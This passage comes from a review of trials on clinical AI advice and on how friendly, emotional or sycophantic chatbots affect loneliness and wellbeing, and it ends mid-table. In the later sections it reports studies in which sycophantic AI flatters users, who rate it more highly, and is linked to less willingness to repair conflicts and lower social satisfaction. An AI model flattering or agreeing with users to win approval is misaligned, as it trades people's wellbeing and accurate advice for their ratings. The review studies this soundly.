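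The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. That rules out a dramatic benefit, but a smaller one could still be worthwhile, especially as the model cost about four cents per patient. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

As in the first study, the visits looked better on review when the clinician had used AI. Reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate. Among the 826 patients who completed a satisfaction survey, the median score was 4 in both groups. Patients never saw the tool, so it could have affected their satisfaction only through the visit, and they may not have been able to tell a better treatment plan from a worse one.

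Clinicians often didn't follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified 72% of the time. Unlike in the first study, clinicians received no incentives to follow the advice. The trial therefore measured what happens when clinicians have access to such a tool in ordinary conditions. Patients might benefit more if clinicians followed more of its good advice.

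Individual clinicians can still be right that the tool helped. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a Penda clinical officer named Njeri heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and credited AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect. A specialist confirmed the defect and prescribed medication. "That child would have just gone home," she said. She can't be certain of that, but if she is right, a 14-day count of treatment failures could easily have missed the benefit, because a child with an undiagnosed heart defect may seem well two weeks later.

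## The 2025 OpenAI and MIT studies of emotional use

Unlike recovery from an infection, loneliness has no obvious point at which to check it, so researchers have to ask people how lonely they feel and ask again weeks later. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of affective use, which means engaging emotionally with a chatbot, such as by seeking support or expressing affection. One study examined how people were already using ChatGPT, and the other was a 28-day randomised trial.

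In October the researchers revised the trial's results, and the effects of voice and conversation topic they had reported in March disappeared. The remaining finding was an association between choosing to use the chatbot more and ending up worse off.

### How the classifiers worked

Phang and colleagues studied ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, in which one model takes in the user's speech and answers aloud. They expected talking to encourage more emotional use than typing. Each day from late 2024, they added the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in this mode to a group of heavy users. People stayed in the group even if they later used ChatGPT less. For comparison, the researchers drew a random sample of users of the same mode.

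Neither group represents ChatGPT users in general. Nearly 70% of the people in the trial had never spoken aloud to ChatGPT before, and people like them could not have appeared in the platform study. The researchers also labelled only spoken conversations, so they would miss the emotional use of someone who talked about recipes but typed about a divorce.

Phang and colleagues wrote 25 classifiers, each a question that a language model answers about a conversation. Five are broad and cover loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 cover narrower signs of emotion, which the researchers call affective cues. Twelve of these concern the user's messages, such as whether the user seeks comfort or prefers the chatbot to friends. Six concern the chatbot's messages, such as whether it claims to be sentient. Two concern an exchange between the user and the chatbot,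 such as whether the chatbot accepts the title of girlfriend or husband.

The "Pet Name" classifier checks whether the chatbot addressed the user as "honey", "sweetie", "baby" or something similar. For example, it should flag ChatGPT's reply if a user describes a miserable weekend alone and ChatGPT answers, "I'm here for you, sweetie."

1. The language model answers the broad questions about the whole conversation. Each narrow classifier is tied to one or more of these, and runs only if at least one of them gets a yes.
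2. If the conversation passes, the model receives the question about pet names and answers yes, no or unsure. Its instructions tell it to disregard fiction, so dialogue for a romance novel shouldn't count.
3. A yes marks the conversation as containing a pet name.
4. The user's score is the share of their conversations with that mark. Someone with three such conversations out of 60 scores 5%.

The broad questions save a lot of computing because most conversations contain little emotion. But the narrow classifiers can't detect anything in a conversation that the broad questions have filtered out, so they may miss a user's affectionate thanks to ChatGPT in the middle of a cheerful chat about gardening.

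Some of the classifiers are loosely defined. The one for distress when the chatbot is unavailable also covers frustration at the chatbot "otherwise failing to serve the user's purpose", so it could flag a user who swears after getting a wrong bus timetable. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of examples and warn that individual labels may be wrong. They use the labels to describe patterns across many conversations.

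Long conversations create another problem when a classifier checks every message separately, as it did in the trial. If it wrongly says yes to 1% of messages, a conversation with five messages has about a 5% chance of a false mark, and one with 100 messages has a 63% chance. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would seem more emotional even if they weren't. The researchers tested a correction. Let $N$ be the number of messages checked, $m$ the number that got a yes, and $K$ the length of a standard conversation. For conversations at least that long, the corrected score is

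$$1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

The corrected score is the chance that $K$ messages picked at random would include at least one yes. With one yes among 100 messages and $K = 10$, the corrected score is 0.1, while the uncorrected score is 1. The correction lowered the scores of the trial's heaviest users somewhat, but they still showed more affective cues than other participants. In the platform study, the model read each conversation all at once, so errors didn't build up message by message in the same way.

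### A small group of emotional users

The classifiers labelled more than 3 million conversations. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group did, and some, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

Phang and colleagues then looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For most classifiers, most of these users triggered the classifier in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a small number did so in more than half of their conversations.

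Even among the heaviest users of ChatGPT, a small number of people accounted for most of the affective use. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint statement with the MIT team, calls emotional engagement "rare in real-world usage". That seems fair as a share of conversations, especially as the classifiers detected fewer cues in typed conversations than in spoken ones. But the number of people involved could still be large, because ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time. A habit shared by one in a thousand of them would involve more than 400,000 people.

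A small group like this is hard to study with averages. Suppose emotional use made 1% of users lonelier by a full point on a four-point scale, a very large change. The average for all users would rise by only 0.01, too little for most surveys to detect. A trial with 981 people would include about ten of these users, spread across all its experimental groups.

### Calling ChatGPT a friend

In mid-November 2024, a pop-up on the ChatGPT website invited people in both groups to answer 11 questions. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. In ten of the questions, people rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" or "I will feel upset if ChatGPT's voice changes significantly".

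The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority of either group agreed with those statements. The survey may have missed many of the people who talked to ChatGPT most, because answering was optional and the pop-up appeared only on the website, while voice mode had first come out on phones.

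The researchers used an account identifier to match survey answers to conversation labels for about 400 heavy users. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. They also more often expressed affection, sought support and described the chatbot as if it were human.

This match gives some reason to trust the classifiers, because the language model labelled the conversations without knowing how the users would describe their relationship with ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues also suggest that affective cues can be useful signals of how users' wellbeing turns out. The survey doesn't support that very well. Someone can think of a chatbot as a friend and still be happy, and the survey answers came from the same period as the conversations, so they don't show what happened afterwards.

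The survey question closest to a delayed outcome was whether ChatGPT had increased or decreased people's desire to interact with others. Users had to judge this effect themselves, which would require knowing how sociable they would have felt without ChatGPT.

### Following heavy users for three months

Phang and colleagues also checked whether heavy users became more emotional with ChatGPT over time. They looked at people with at least 14 days of use, roughly half the group. For each day that a person used ChatGPT, they calculated the share of conversations that triggered a classifier, then fitted a straight line through the daily figures. A rising line meant, for example, that pet names were appearing in a growing share of that person's conversations.

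Most lines were flat or falling, and a few rose. This is mildly reassuring, since it gives no sign that heavy users generally drift into emotional use. But it would miss any earlier drift, because people entered the study only after they had become one of the day's heaviest users.

The rising lines are difficult to interpret. Three emotional conversations in a month will make a user's line rise if they happen to come late and fall if they come early. Some users probably did become more attached to ChatGPT, but the researchers had no information about their lives, so they couldn't tell whether the cause was the chatbot or something else, such as a bereavement.

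### The trial

The platform study recorded what people did with ChatGPT, but only the trial measured changes in participants' wellbeing. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They analysed data from the 981 people who completed it, out of 2,539 recruited.

Each participant received a ChatGPT account that the researchers had set up in one of three modes:

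- **Text**, with Advanced Voice Mode switched off.
- **Neutral voice**, with instructions to be "formal, composed, and efficient".
- **Engaging voice**, with instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions.

The researchers also randomly assigned each participant one of three types of daily conversation. Some received personal prompts, such as a request for help reflecting on their most treasured memory, and some received non-personal prompts, such as a request for help with budgeting. The rest could talk about whatever they liked. The three modes and three conversation types made nine groups, averaging 109 people each.

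People in the voice groups could still type, so the modes overlapped somewhat. To count as completing the trial, they had to have at least ten spoken conversations over the 28 days.

The engaging voice also didn't produce the most emotional conversations. The text chatbot used more affective cues than either voice. The engaging voice used more than the neutral one, but users didn't clearly respond with more of their own. Personal prompts led to more emotional conversations, as the researchers intended.

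Most participants used the chatbot little more than the trial required. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, 2025), a commentary on the March results, points out that people averaged 5.32 minutes a day, when the minimum was five. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The trial therefore contains little information about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

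### The four scales

Fang and colleagues measured wellbeing with four questionnaires. Each person's score is the average of their answers.

| Scale | What it measures | Range | Worse result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULS-8, a short UCLA Loneliness Scale | Feelings of loneliness and isolation | 1 to 4 | Higher |
| LSNS-6, the Lubben Social Network Scale | Contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | Lower |
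| ADS-9, the Affective Dependence Scale | Emotional dependence, including intense longing and loss of autonomy | 1 to 5 | Higher |
| PCUS, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Signs of addiction, such as preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control | 1 to 5 | Higher |

On the loneliness scale, someone who moves up one answer category on two of the eight questions gains 0.25 points. The researchers first measured loneliness and socialising before the trial, but didn't measure dependence and problematic use until the end of the first week.

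Some of the scales are better tests than others of whether heavy use goes with harm. People who are preoccupied with ChatGPT and struggle to stop using it will usually use it more, so some association between time spent and problematic use is almost inevitable. The loneliness and socialising questions don't mention chatbots, so if people who use ChatGPT more see less of their friends, that result isn't true by definition.

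### March and October

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the revised paper by Fang, Liu and colleagues, has quite different findings from the March version, although the titles differ mainly by the word "extended".

| | March 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice compared with text | For the same time spent, voice users were less lonely, less dependent and had less problematic use | No significant effect |
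| Personal compared with open-ended conversations | For the same time spent, people were lonelier but less dependent and had less problematic use | No significant effect |
| More time with the chatbot | More loneliness and less socialising, with the heaviest users also more dependent | Consistently worse outcomes, whatever the assigned mode or topic |
| Attitudes to the chatbot | People who saw it as a friend that could fit into their life did worse | Higher trust and social attraction went with more dependence and problematic use |

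In the March results, people who used the neutral voice for longer also socialised less and had more problematic use than text users. People who were already highly dependent improved more with the engaging voice than with text. OpenAI said that non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially with heavy use. The October results don't support either conclusion a chatbot designer might have drawn from these findings: that a warm voice is safer than text, or that small talk is riskier than talk about feelings.

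Some online copies of the revised paper still contain the March text. The quickest way to identify the version is to check the abstract. In the revised abstract, the researchers report that they detected no significant effects from the experimental conditions.

### Weaknesses in the March comparisons

Fang and colleagues don't explain in the revised abstract why the effects of voice and topic disappeared, but the March comparisons had weaknesses that could produce false positives. One weakness was the number of tests. Comparing two voice modes with text, and two conversation types with open-ended chat, on four scales takes 16 tests, not counting any for time spent. If nothing had any effect, about one of the 16 should still look significant by chance.

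The researchers also compared voice and text users who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. People chose how long to chat after being randomly assigned to voice or text, so those who spent the same time may differ in other ways, which could make this comparison less fair than comparing everyone.

In a made-up example, half the people in each group are lonely, and neither voice nor text changes that. With text, everyone chats for five minutes a day. With voice, the lonely half enjoys the company and chats for ten, while the rest still chat for five. Among people who chat for five minutes, half the text users are lonely and none of the voice users are, so voice seems to have cured loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, would remove the error in this simple example, but it wouldn't account for differences that the starting questionnaire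 missed.

Time spent was also difficult to measure. If a user sent the next message within a minute, the researchers counted the gap as time spent; otherwise, they counted 15 seconds. Someone who spent three minutes typing a message could therefore be credited with 15 seconds. Phang and colleagues expected this to lower the estimates for text in particular. If it did, text users had used the chatbot for longer than voice users with the same estimated time, which may have made text look worse.

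### What the October result rules out

Random assignment makes the October result the better evidence about voice and topic, but "no significant effect" doesn't mean the effects are zero. With about 327 people in each mode, a comparison of two modes had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, by the usual formula. The chance was higher on a scale where starting scores closely predict final ones. The study would probably have detected a large average effect of voice.

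Smaller effects remain possible, as do large effects on a few people. The conditions were also fairly mild. The engaging voice differed from the neutral one by a paragraph of instructions about tone, and most people used either one for about five minutes a day. A companion app that remembers a user's life, sends messages first and acts as a romantic partner differs from ordinary ChatGPT far more than these two voices differ from each other.

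### Why time spent can't show cause

The association between heavier use and worse outcomes remained after the revision. Phang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and the change in socialising. With 981 people, chance would almost never produce a correlation that strong. The relationship is still modest, with time spent accounting for about 5% of the variation in how much people's socialising changed. The clearest declines were among the heaviest users.

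But participants chose how long to chat, and Ophir and colleagues argue that lonelier or more vulnerable people may have used the chatbot more. They object to a sentence in the March paper saying that long daily use "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes", which sounds like a claim about cause. The joint statement OpenAI published the same week more carefully described the links with usage as correlations that didn't establish cause.

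Ophir and colleagues are right about that, but one of their arguments doesn't work. They imagine a participant called Jonny, who starts with the highest possible loneliness score, 32 summed over eight answers, and improves to 22 while using the chatbot a lot. They say the analysis would still associate heavy use with a high final score. But the regression controlled for starting scores, and each extra point at the start predicted about 0.88 extra points at the end. If the average participant scored 16 throughout, someone who started at 32 should finish at about 30. Jonny's 22 is far lower, so Jonny would count as evidence that heavy use goes with less loneliness.

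The commentary also recommends analysing changes in scores, and the correlation of −0.217 is based on such changes. So if loneliness at the start is all that matters, lonely people's greater use of chatbots can't fully explain the correlation.

A better version of the objection is that participants' lives can change after the trial starts. Suppose a participant's flatmate moves out in the second week. The participant sees fewer people, has empty evenings and talks to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day. By the fourth week they use the chatbot more and socialise less, although the chatbot had nothing to do with the flatmate leaving. The questionnaire they filled in before the trial wouldn't show this, because they weren't isolated then. Chatbot use might also reduce socialising, as when someone skips a phone call to a friend because they have already talked the day over with ChatGPT. Both people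 would have the same scores and minutes of use.

To separate the effect of longer chatbot use from differences between the people who choose it, researchers would have to assign the time. They could ask a random half of participants to use a chatbot for five minutes a day and the other half for 30, then compare the two groups as assigned, including people who ignored the instruction. Ophir and colleagues recommend an experiment of this kind. One difficulty is that 30 minutes of required use may not have the same effect as 30 minutes that a lonely person wants.

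### No group without a chatbot

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start, and they also socialised less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether it caused either change. Loneliness might have fallen anyway over the four weeks, or answering daily questions about their feelings might have affected it. People who sign up when they feel unusually lonely also tend to return to their normal level. Among other corrections, Phang and colleagues would add a group that filled in the questionnaires without using a chatbot, to show how much change to expect without one.

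Ophir and colleagues treat the fall in loneliness as the trial's main finding, and think it fits the long-standing clinical view that people benefit from expressing themselves and feeling heard. This is odd, because their commentary criticises others for inferring cause from an association. The fall was measured without a comparison group, and the part of the finding that involved a comparison, an extra benefit from the engaging voice, is no longer a finding in the revised version.

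They make a better point about what the comparison group should do. People who spend four weeks without a chatbot miss out on the novelty and daily routine as well as the emotional conversation. People who discuss budgeting with the same chatbot are a closer comparison for testing whether emotional conversation matters. The trial had such a group, and in October its outcomes didn't differ significantly from the others. The trial can't answer the separate question of whether using a chatbot at all makes people more or less lonely.

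### Which early signals the researchers linked to outcomes

Participants reported their mood after each daily session. Fang and colleagues also collected ratings of satisfaction and conversation quality. Little of this data appears in the main findings.

| Early signal | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|
| Time spent in the trial | Changes on all four scales |
| Affective cues on the platform | Survey answers from the same period |
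| Affective cues in the trial | Time spent, and scores at the start |
| Mood after each session | No later outcome in the main findings |
| Satisfaction and conversation quality | No later outcome in the main findings |

The main findings link only one of these early signals, time spent, to a later change in the same person, and time spent isn't a judgement of anything. Neither study's main findings link a user's rating of an answer to how that user felt weeks later.

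Heavier users showed more affective cues and also did worse, but this does not establish that people who showed more cues did worse. Phang and colleagues' data contain a counterexample to this kind of reasoning. People who socialised little at the start tended to use the chatbot more, and people who used it more tended to socialise less by the end. Yet people who socialised little at the start tended to socialise *more* by the end, probably because unusually low scores tend to rise when researchers measure them again.

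Each participant answered up to 28 daily questions about how they felt after using ChatGPT, and later completed the four scales. Researchers could use these records to test directly whether, among people who started out equally lonely, those who usually felt better after a session were less lonely at the end. If they were lonelier, a company that judged its chatbot by users' mood after each conversation would be rewarding the wrong thing. Either result would be only an association, since nobody assigned the moods.

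The trial comes closest to linking approval with an outcome in its revised finding about trust and social attraction, which are judgements of the chatbot as a whole. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more and were more socially attracted to it also reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. Liking the chatbot may lead some people to depend on it, or people who already depend on it may describe it more warmly. The questionnaires also overlap, because a person who longs to talk to a chatbot is likely to say it is good company.

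## Later experiments on mood and wellbeing

In several trials after the MIT one, researchers tested how a likeable chatbot affects people. They randomly assigned the traits that make it likeable, then compared what people thought of it at the time with how they were doing weeks later. Another trial took AI away from people who already used it.

### Setting how friendly the AI is

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how hard an AI tried to befriend its users. They call this behavior relationship-seeking, and it includes joking, claiming to have feelings or life experience, confiding in the user and taking a personal interest in them. The usual way to produce it is to give the chatbot written instructions, as the MIT team did for its two voices, but users can override these. When simulated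 users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking.

Kirk and colleagues instead altered the model's internal calculations. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer while the model is running. If $h$ is the list the layer produced and $v$ is the steering vector, the next layer receives

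$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how warm the model's replies are. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is at its warmest, and at −1 it is cold and formal. If a user mentions a bad day at work, the warm reply might be "I know the feeling, tell me everything", while the cold one might list ways to reduce stress.

To find $v$, the researchers collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They then searched for a list of numbers that made the first reply more likely when added and less likely when subtracted. They did not change the model, Llama-3.1-70B. With this method, simulated users who asked the model to change its manner shifted it by less than a quarter of a point.

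The dial affects sycophancy as well as friendliness. The model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at $\lambda = -1.5$ to 89% at $\lambda = 1.5$, settings slightly beyond those in the trial. People who got a friendlier AI therefore probably got a more sycophantic one too.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five dial settings, to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the AI was. Those assigned emotional topics also recorded their mood before and after. At the start and end of the month, everyone answered questionnaires on anxiety, depression, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing, which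 the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health.

The table compares the friendlier settings (above 0) with the colder ones (below 0).

| Measure | Difference with a friendlier AI |
|---|---|
| Engaging, out of 100 | +7.4 |
| Likeable, out of 100 | +5.4 |
| Helpful, out of 100 | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood after a conversation, out of 100 | +2.5 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations (range −0.05 to 0.05) |
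| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (range −0.02 to 0.10) |

The friendlier AI's advantages also shrank. It was 11 points more engaging than the colder one in the first session but 4 points more by the twentieth. About half of that change came from people finding the friendlier AI less engaging over time, and half from finding the colder one more engaging. The lift in mood from the friendlier AI fell by 0.12 points per session, compared with a statistically uncertain 0.04 for the colder one. If those trends were linear, the gap in mood shrank from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the last.

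The health results are fairly precise, so a friendlier AI is unlikely to have changed users' health by much more than a tenth of a standard deviation on average over the month. A company that compared the two kinds of AI on first-day ratings would pick the friendlier one. But that AI's advantage in ratings would be nearly three times as large on the first day as a month later, and it would not make users healthier.

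People who discussed emotional matters with the AI ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To check whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the AI only once. The emotional group was about as well as the people with a single session, and the political group was better off. The researchers therefore suspect that the emotional conversations more likely failed to help than did harm. But they hadn't randomly assigned people to one session or a month of them, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

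### Missing an AI while enjoying it less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something and wanting it. A smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year but still crave them as much as ever. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar split in how people felt about the AI. They measured liking by people's ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was. Their main measure of wanting was how strongly people agreed each Friday with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

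Agreement was 6 points out of 100 higher with a friendlier AI. It rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster with a friendlier AI, even as that AI became less engaging. People also felt less understood by the AI over the weeks. Yet those with a friendlier AI were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

The researchers also tested attachment without relying on questionnaires. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. However, people with a friendlier AI weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with a colder one.

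Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Both rose for 45% of them and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming. About one more person in every 11 showed this pattern among those who discussed emotional topics with a friendly AI than among those who discussed politics with a cold one.

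That difference is better evidence than the 23% figure, because the researchers assigned the AI and the topics at random. The 23% depends on the directions of two lines fitted to each person's answers, so it includes people whose feelings barely changed. Most of the increase in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, and people can be sorry to lose a routine that has become a little dull. Although the friendlier AI lost much of its appeal, people still found it more engaging than the colder one on the last day. Wanting and liking moved in different directions, but few people in this trial were craving something they had stopped enjoying, as an addict might.

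### Three weeks of agreement

Other researchers varied how far the AI agreed with people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. In an experiment described in their 2025 preprint of the same title, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI rated its answers 9% higher for quality and were 10% less willing to make amends than those who talked to a less agreeable one. The researchers measured both right after the conversation, so it is not known how often people later apologized.

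Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed people for longer. In the fourth of their five studies, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of four groups for three weeks. People in three of the groups each had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o, and those in the fourth had none. The sycophantic version supported whatever the user thought. The neutral version used a second pass by the model to remove affirming language from its replies. The challenging version questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery is most likely to matter there.

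People found the sycophantic AI more helpful than either of the others and felt more understood by it. They also felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. Over the three weeks, they didn't come to see it as more helpful, but they did feel increasingly understood, even though the AI had no memory of earlier conversations. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

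The sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-world social interactions over the three weeks, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a small difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people and felt about equally understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues think that people who always get understanding replies from a chatbot judge their friends by a higher standard. For example, someone used to getting such replies at once may have less patience with a sister who needs the background explained.

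The data fit this explanation, since the narrower gap between feeling understood by AI and by people statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the researchers did not assign the size of that gap, so something else could have affected both it and satisfaction. For example, a person who has a bad month with friends will feel less understood by them and less satisfied with them, whatever the AI does.

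It is also unclear which of the two AIs caused the difference in social satisfaction. The researchers measured social satisfaction weekly, but the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so the published comparison is between the two groups of AI users. Flattery may have made people less satisfied with their friends, or the neutral AI may have made them more satisfied, perhaps by encouraging them to consider both sides of a quarrel.

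In the fifth study, 500 other people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue talking to. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that used this vote to choose a version would pick the one whose users were less satisfied with the people around them in the three-week study. That is close to the surrogate paradox, except that the votes and the satisfaction ratings came from different samples.

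### A chatbot, a fellow student or a journal

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested whether a supportive chatbot is better for a lonely person than some other daily activity, which none of the earlier comparisons shows. The participants were 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some texted a fellow student they didn't know, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Li's team designed Sam to behave like an ideal friend by listening to students, validating their feelings and checking in on them.

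Students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, according to UBC's account of the trial, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). But after two weeks, Sam's users were no less lonely than the students who kept a journal. Loneliness fell only among students who texted another student, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

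Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so judging the conversations by how caring the replies were would have meant choosing the wrong treatment for loneliness. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, since students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. A simpler possibility is that a fellow student can become a real friend. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details when the study ended.

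The comparison wasn't quite even because the human pairs met briefly in person before they started texting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting may explain part of the human group's improvement, but not why Sam did no better than writing a daily sentence in a journal. With about 99 students in each group, though, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, so the results may not apply to isolated older people who have no classmates to text.

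Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, got a similar result over three weeks. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, there was no significant difference in loneliness or social health between the groups. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group after one week and after two, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

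Participants' own accounts of the benefit were a poor guide to their measured social health. The more humanlike people thought Replika was, the more they said it had helped their relationships with family and friends, with a strong correlation of 0.71 on the last day. But how humanlike they thought it was had no detectable relationship with their scores on a separate social health questionnaire.

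Some trials have had better results for AI. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave half of 486 American students an app called Flourish for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. The app's chatbot suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster among students with the app. App users also reported more positive mood and a stronger sense of belonging, but no improvement in depression, anxiety or stress.

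This is only modest evidence for the app. Students on a waiting list know they are missing out, and the trial had no comparison activity like Li's journal. The p-values for the six main benefits all fell between .02 and .05, so each result only just passed the usual threshold. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it.

Approval and later benefit can also coincide. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that one session with a chatbot designed to change how people thought about a breakup reduced their distress, and that the reduction lasted to the follow-up seven days later. When asked on the day of the session whether they would recommend the chatbot, its users gave it 7.9 out of 10, while people who had only answered survey questions gave their app 5.8. The chatbot addressed one specific problem, and people may find it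 easier to judge whether a conversation has helped with a breakup than whether a month of chatting has improved their social life.

### Two weeks without AI

The trials so far mostly gave people a chatbot they hadn't chosen, for a few minutes a day. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to stop using AI assistants. About half, chosen at random, stopped for 14 days, and the others stopped for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

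This trial has no measure of immediate approval, since nobody rated any answers. It is useful here because, unlike the OpenAI and MIT trial, it had a group randomly assigned to go without AI. It also concerns ordinary use. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI, in standard deviations |
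|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Loneliness two weeks after use resumed | −0.16 |

In daily reports, the people who had given up AI also said they interacted with more people than the one-day group did. That difference grew over the two weeks, as did the difference in time spent socialising. They didn't spend detectably more or less time working, and their mood and general wellbeing didn't change significantly.

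Zhao and colleagues think AI replaces small occasions for contact. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe, for example, may phone their mother. In written comments, 7.7% of the people who stopped for two weeks said they had turned to others for help or conversation they would normally have sought from AI, while 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all. The explanation fits the association that *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found in surveys of Character.AI users. It fits less well with the finding that daily time with AI made no difference to the effect on loneliness, because if AI replaces contact with other people, its heaviest users should gain most from stopping. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because they had built more of their routines around it.

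The follow-up result is striking because participants were free to use AI again. The effect seems larger than during the two weeks, but the estimates are too uncertain to say that it grew. By the usual formula, the reduction could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations during the two weeks, and from 0.03 to 0.30 at follow-up. The effect may have lasted because people kept some of their new habits. Those who had stopped for two weeks said they were still using AI less, although the difference in actual use wasn't significant among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records.

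Everyone knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, and people who expect a break from technology to help them may report that it did. Those who complied with the longer break also earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the shorter one. But if the money or the expectation had just made them more cheerful, their mood scores should have improved too. Dropout is a more serious concern, because 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group left before the final survey. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for this. Of those who stayed in the two-week group, 19% used AI when they weren't supposed to, which probably made the measured effect smaller than the effect of stopping completely.

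The results also apply only to people who would give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who depends on it for their job, or who has nobody else to talk to, would probably have turned the offer down.

### How the results compare

| Trial | Comparison | Feelings at the time | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendlier or colder AI, 4 weeks | More engaging, better mood | No difference in emotional or social health |
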